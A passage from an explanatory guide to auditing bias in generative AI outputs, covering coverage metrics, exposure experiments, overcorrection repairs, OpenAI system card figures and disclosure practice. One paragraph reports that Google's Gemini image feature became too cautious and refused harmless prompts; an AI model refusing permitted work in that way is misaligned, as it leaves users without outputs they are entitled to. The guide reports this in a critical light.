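- **In-boundary rate:** the share of model texts that have at least one human text as a neighbour.

In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer is close to both lasso answers and its second matches the swing, so coverage is 3/4. Nobody suggested a lash, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

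Coverage of 100% isn't a realistic target, because even a second group of people wouldn't reach every answer of the first. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each model with a fresh human sample of the same size. They averaged the results over five open models, each at a low and a high temperature:

| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, people |
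|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35% | 89% | 94% | 90% |
| Ten unrelated words | 39% | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 47% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

The models' texts were a little more likely than new human texts to resemble something a person had written, but they covered at most about half as much of the human range. The gap was largest for unusual human texts. Each model added to the pool increased coverage by less than the one before, which suggests that the models miss many of the same texts. Raising the temperature increased coverage of the fan fiction from 40% to 53%, still well below the human level.

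The exact figures depend on the radius. For fan fiction, the models' coverage was 36% of the human level with a small radius, 53% with the standard one and 70% with a large one. The models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might cover more. Some of the difference in fan fiction may also come from the assignment, because the models wrote complete stories on request, while the human texts came from a fan site where people write for other fans.

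A coverage score also doesn't identify what is missing. Yang and colleagues took the model with the highest coverage and compared the 1,085 human passages it reached with the 915 it missed. The missed passages less often named familiar characters and places, and more often used sentence fragments or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Romances between a man and a woman were 6 percentage points more common in the passages the model reached. Romances between two men were slightly less common there, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had to define these features and code the passages for them, so they still needed a codebook.

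Neighbouring stories can also differ in content. Two people and two AI judges compared pairs of fan fiction passages in which the model had supposedly reached the human text. On average, they found the events clearly similar in 32% of pairs and the relationships clearly similar in 40%. Changing "Marcus and Sarah" to "Marcus and Daniel" alters a few words in a love story and may barely move its embedding. A set with no queer couples could therefore have high coverage, and more varied settings could raise its score without adding any queer couples.

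Coverage is more useful for finding omissions in the codebook. An auditor who has human stories written to the same prompt can read the ones that no model text closely resembles and add entries for whatever they have in common.

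## What an audit result proves and how it is used

Suppose an audit finds that 99% of a chatbot's love stories are about a man and a woman. A campaigner who concludes that the chatbot harms gay people is making three claims: the pattern exists, people are exposed to it, and the exposure harms them.

A content analysis supports only the claim that the pattern exists, and only for the prompts and settings in the audit. Coding more stories won't show exposure or harm. To show exposure, the campaigner would need to know how many people ask for love stories and what they do with the stories. Showing harm would require evidence about the people themselves, such as a change in what they believe or whom they hire.

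### Cultivation theory

Gerbner wanted to connect all three claims for television. His cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television come to think the real world is more like the one on screen. To test it, his team asked survey questions with one answer closer to television drama and another closer to official statistics. For example, they asked people to estimate their own chance of being involved in violence in a given week. They then checked whether heavy viewers chose the television answer more often than light viewers.

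The main criticism is that heavy and light viewers differ in other ways. Someone who is poor, elderly or living in a dangerous neighbourhood may both watch more television and have more reason to fear crime. Gerbner's team usually controlled for these characteristics one at a time. When the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed the survey data in 1980 and controlled for several at once, most of the relationship disappeared. Gerbner and colleagues replied that heavy viewing brings the opinions of different groups closer together, which an overall average can hide. But a survey taken once can't show whether television makes people fearful or fearful people stay at home and watch television.

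The theory also assumes that heavy viewers see much the same messages whatever they choose to watch, which was plausible when three networks dominated American television. Each chatbot user receives different text, but the assumption may still roughly hold if nearly every request for a love story produces a straight couple. Hours of use would be a poor measure of exposure because someone who writes software with a chatbot all day may never read a love story.

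### Experiments on exposure

Experiments avoid the problem of differing viewers by assigning what each person sees. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 Americans, 423 of whom finished the task. Participants searched Google and uploaded one result per search. One group searched for images of 22 occupations, another searched for text about them in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

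The researchers measured the strength of these associations from 0 to 1, regardless of direction. The average was 0.06 higher in the image group than in the text or control group, which barely differed from each other. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after image searches.

The participants also took an implicit bias test of how readily they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored higher than the control group, and still did three days later, but the immediate difference from the text group wasn't statistically significant. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive. In a later experiment with 459 people, reported in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, image searches also amplified age-related gender bias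 in hiring preferences, which is closer to a harm than a rating is.

Generated pictures of people, like image search results, usually can't avoid showing gender. But Guilbeault and colleagues compared images with text, so their experiment doesn't show what effect a more balanced set of images would have. An older experiment by Kay and colleagues comes closer to testing this because it changed the gender mix of search results.

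AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, also varied the mix of people shown. In each of three preregistered experiments, 600 Americans saw eight magazine covers, eight film posters or no images. Participants who saw posters with all-white casts gave lower estimates of the share of leadership positions held by black people (by 4.7 percentage points), Asian people (9.5) and Latinos (2.9). Posters with diverse casts raised the estimates for black people and Latinos by about 4 points each, but not for Asian people.

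The magazine-cover experiment is less encouraging than the paper's title. Diverse covers raised ratings of Asian people's attractiveness by 8.9 points and of Latinos' by 5.1, but did not significantly change ratings of black people. Ratings of white people also rose by 8.1 points, so the gap between white and Asian people barely narrowed, and the gap between white people and Latinos widened. In the remaining experiment, posters of actresses in revealing clothes slightly increased agreement that women in media "are cast for their looks", while posters of actresses in other clothes had no significant effect.

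Human designers made these images, and participants saw eight in a row, while few users of an image generator would view that many on a single theme. But the contrast between all-white and mixed sets resembles that between a model that keeps producing the most common kind of image and one that varies its output.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether AI-generated images change people's judgements. They asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from a new set of six faces, one from each of six combinations of race and gender. They then saw the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and did the task again. They chose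 white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw fractals instead, the rate fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 13 (a standardised effect of 0.46).

This experiment applies most directly to generated output because its images were AI-generated. But a comparison with fractals can't separate the effect of a lopsided set from the effect of seeing any financial managers. A third group with a balanced set of managers would have shown the difference. It may also matter that participants knew the images came from an AI model. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI model's answers. Half the groups were more sad, but by the end, participants called 61.4% of all the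 groups more sad when they knew the answers came from AI, and 55.3% when they believed the same answers came from a person.

The experiments support only the claim that brief exposure to lopsided images can shift beliefs by a few points soon afterwards. No participant used a generator for months, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. An auditor can cite these experiments as a reason to care about a pattern, but shouldn't report the shift in beliefs as an effect of the audited outputs.

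### "Just ask for something else"

Gillespie notes that designers of these tools might object that a user who wants a queer love story can simply ask for one. Asking worked when he tried it.

Gillespie's main reply is that a tool that supplies stories about gay couples only on request never reaches people who would not ask for them. Gay readers may long to see themselves in stories, but other people, including those who are indifferent or hostile, also learn from these stories that gay couples belong in public life. He compares relying on requests to claiming that one cable channel with black characters removes the need for them on every other channel.

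He also argues that people tend to stick with defaults. Nearly all the stories he received satisfied the request, so a user would have little reason to try again. Some users may not know how to write a more precise prompt, and others may not notice that the story could have been different.

The reply is persuasive for someone who asks for any love story, but weaker for a novelist who already has two characters in mind. Estimating how many users are in each position requires usage data. The objection also assumes that users can get a characteristic by asking for it, which an auditor can test with a second set of prompts that specify the characteristic. Asking doesn't always work. Rios-Sialer found that some stories avoided a male nurse even though the opening called for one.

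Gillespie considers having the tool ask users about the characters before it writes. This would remind users that they had assumed something, but there is no natural limit to the questions it could ask about age, class, disability and religion. Users might also move to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

### Outputs that users edit or discard

Many people use generated text as a draft. Gillespie suggests that the text's defaults may matter less if users see it as raw material to improve, or may do more damage because the defaults become harder to notice.

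Whether a discarded output should count depends on the claim. Suppose an office worker asks for four pictures of an engineer, all four show men, and the worker puts one in a presentation to 50 colleagues. An audit of the model should count all four pictures, and so should a study of what the worker saw, since the worker looked at the discarded ones too. A study of what the colleagues saw should count one picture with 50 viewers.

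For edited text, a researcher could ask volunteers to save both the draft and the final version, then apply the same codebook to each. If people often changed the names and tone of a story but rarely changed who solves the problem, the draft would be a good guide to the published version only for who solves the problem.

### How a repair can go wrong

A developer who accepts an audit's finding can change the model or add instructions to users' prompts. These changes can overcorrect. Weinmann and colleagues suspected that this had happened when most of the portraits they generated of a "person" showed women.

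The best-known failure came in February 2024, when Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people about three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions black Nazi soldiers, black Vikings and an apparent refusal to depict white people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) acknowledged for Google that some images were inaccurate or even offensive. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, he said the failure happened because Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for cases that clearly shouldn't show one, and because the model had become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

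An overall share would have hidden the first problem, because every black Viking would have counted towards a more diverse set. Auditors therefore need a separate group of prompts for which history or the wording determines who should appear. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of this kind, with prompts such as "The founding fathers". The people in the images matched expectations 97% of the time for GPT-4o's image generator, compared with 92% for its predecessor, DALL·E 3.

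A general instruction to avoid bias can also shift the outputs for every prompt in the same direction. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's Sora to generate 30 short videos for each of 17 occupations and seven awards. They then generated new sets with an added request for output that "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes".

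The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) converts each video into an embedding by averaging the embeddings of 20 frames. For gender, it takes a video's average similarity to a set of videos of men and subtracts its average similarity to a set of videos of women. An occupation's score is the average of these differences over its 30 videos, divided by their standard deviation. A positive score means the occupation's videos are more similar to the videos of men, and a negative score means they are more similar to the videos of women. The researchers scored race the same way.

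The added request shifted the videos towards women and black people for every occupation and award, whichever way they had leaned before. This brought the scores for mostly male and mostly white occupations close to zero. But the scores for nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned female, moved further from zero. The gender score for winners of the Nobel Peace Prize went from −0.10 to −0.26.

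Sun and colleagues also conclude that the request worsened racial bias for janitors and postal workers. This is more debatable because it depends on the standard used to judge bias. Before the request, the videos for the occupations they classed as black-associated leaned slightly towards white people, and the request shifted them past zero, towards black people.

A VEAT score also can't replace a count. The gender score for doctors was close to zero, although human evaluators saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos. Clothing and other details had apparently affected the similarities used to calculate the score. When the researchers compared the videos with sets of male doctors and female doctors instead, the score rose above 0.8, which is conventionally considered a large effect.

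### Prompting towards a chosen target

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the mix. The user might ask for equal shares or for shares that match a country's workforce, which a language model looks up. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and divides the images among these prompts in the chosen proportions. This doesn't settle which share is right, but it makes the choice visible, so an auditor can measure how far the images miss the target:

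error = Σ(*p* − *q*)²

*p* is a group's share of the images, *q* is its target share, and the sum runs over all groups. Nizam and Davis tested a version of Stable Diffusion on 30 occupations, with equal shares of light, medium and dark skin as the target. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. In high-status occupations, the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% of images to 30%.

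Two earlier methods overshot the target on the same prompts. With one, EntiGen, dark skin appeared in 77.9% of the images for high-status occupations and 92.9% for low-status ones, against a target of 33.3%. Its average error was 0.378, nearly three times the error without repair. Nizam and Davis attribute this to training captions, which seldom mention light skin but mention dark skin more often, so the words "dark skin" change an image much more than "light skin" does.

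Even an exact match can leave presentation untouched. In Chakraborty and colleagues' images, women more often posed or stood idle while men worked. Adding "woman" to half the prompts could fix the share and keep that difference, as in this invented example:

| 100 generated firefighters | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 50 |
| Women standing idle | 6 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
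| Men standing idle | 18 (20%) | 10 (20%) |

The women are now half of the firefighters but still stand idle three times as often as the men, and the set contains five times as many idle women as before. The words added to name a group may also change other things, such as the clothes, setting or expression. Nizam and Davis didn't test for this and recommend that future work do so. An audit of a repair should therefore use the full codebook, including the variables that the developer didn't try to fix.

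### What OpenAI publishes

System cards are documents in which AI companies describe a model's risks and test results. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator included a small set-level audit. OpenAI sent each prompt, such as "a doctor", 20 times and coded the people automatically. For prompts about one person, the results were:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
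| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |

OpenAI concluded that the newer generator was less biased on every metric, but acknowledged that its images still favoured men. The published shares show that East Asian people nearly disappeared from the images. The last row shows that 54% of the prompts produced the same gender 20 times in a row.

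That measure is lenient, since one woman among 19 men is enough for a prompt to pass. If every image had a 5% chance of showing a woman, about 64% of the prompts would pass. The card's section on bias also omits the full list of prompts, the error rates of the automated coding and any measure of presentation.

OpenAI wrote that it would use this measure and entropy to track its progress on gender. Neither measure appears in two later system cards for its image products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that 99.1% of 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images had a safe result in the standard mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 1.09% of such prompts led to an unsafe image reaching the user with one model, and 1.41% with the other. Both cards report per-item tests, and neither gives the gender, race or skin tone of people in ordinary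 images. OpenAI may still measure these internally, and its cards don't show what other laboratories publish.

### Repeating the audit

The change from DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o raised one group's share by 19 percentage points and cut another's by more than two thirds, so an audit of the old generator would have been a poor guide to the new one. Auditors therefore need to repeat the work after every announced update and run a smaller sample at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes.

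The repeat audit should use the original prompts and codebook, so that differences in the results come from the product. It should also include some new prompts drawn from the same population, because a developer can fix the product's responses to the published prompts without fixing its responses to others. If the nurses become more varied only in response to the old prompts, the fix doesn't extend to the rest of the population.

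Coders can change between waves too. To check whether they still apply the rules the same way, the auditor can mix some old outputs in with the new ones without telling the coders which is which. If a coder model has changed since the first audit, the auditor should also recode the old outputs with the new version.

### What to disclose

Gillespie's study is small but a good example of disclosure. He reports his collection dates, the state of his account, and the wording of every prompt, and he includes a table of responses for each tool and prompt. He explains that he refreshed the tool between requests, and that Bing sometimes added details from a web search. He also states that he works for Microsoft, whose product he tested, that he had no special access to it, and that nobody at the company had reviewed the results.

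For others to repeat an audit, the report and its attached files should contain:

- the claim, the population and the reference standard, with the registered plan and any departures from it
- the product, version, access route, settings, language, location, account history and collection dates
- every prompt as sent, how the auditor chose it, and any rewritten prompt that the product returned
- every output, linked to its prompt, including refusals and errors
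- the codebook, the coders' training and their original codes, plus the exact version and instructions of any coder model
- the counts for each prompt and the code that produced the totals and margins of error
- who paid for the audit and what ties the auditor has to the companies involved.

The outputs are the most important thing to save because companies withdraw models. Nobody can now send Gillespie's prompts to the tools he tested, but anyone with the stored responses could apply a new codebook to them. Publishing the prompts, however, lets a developer tune the model to pass the audit. An auditor who plans another wave can withhold a random third of the prompts and their outputs until that wave is complete.
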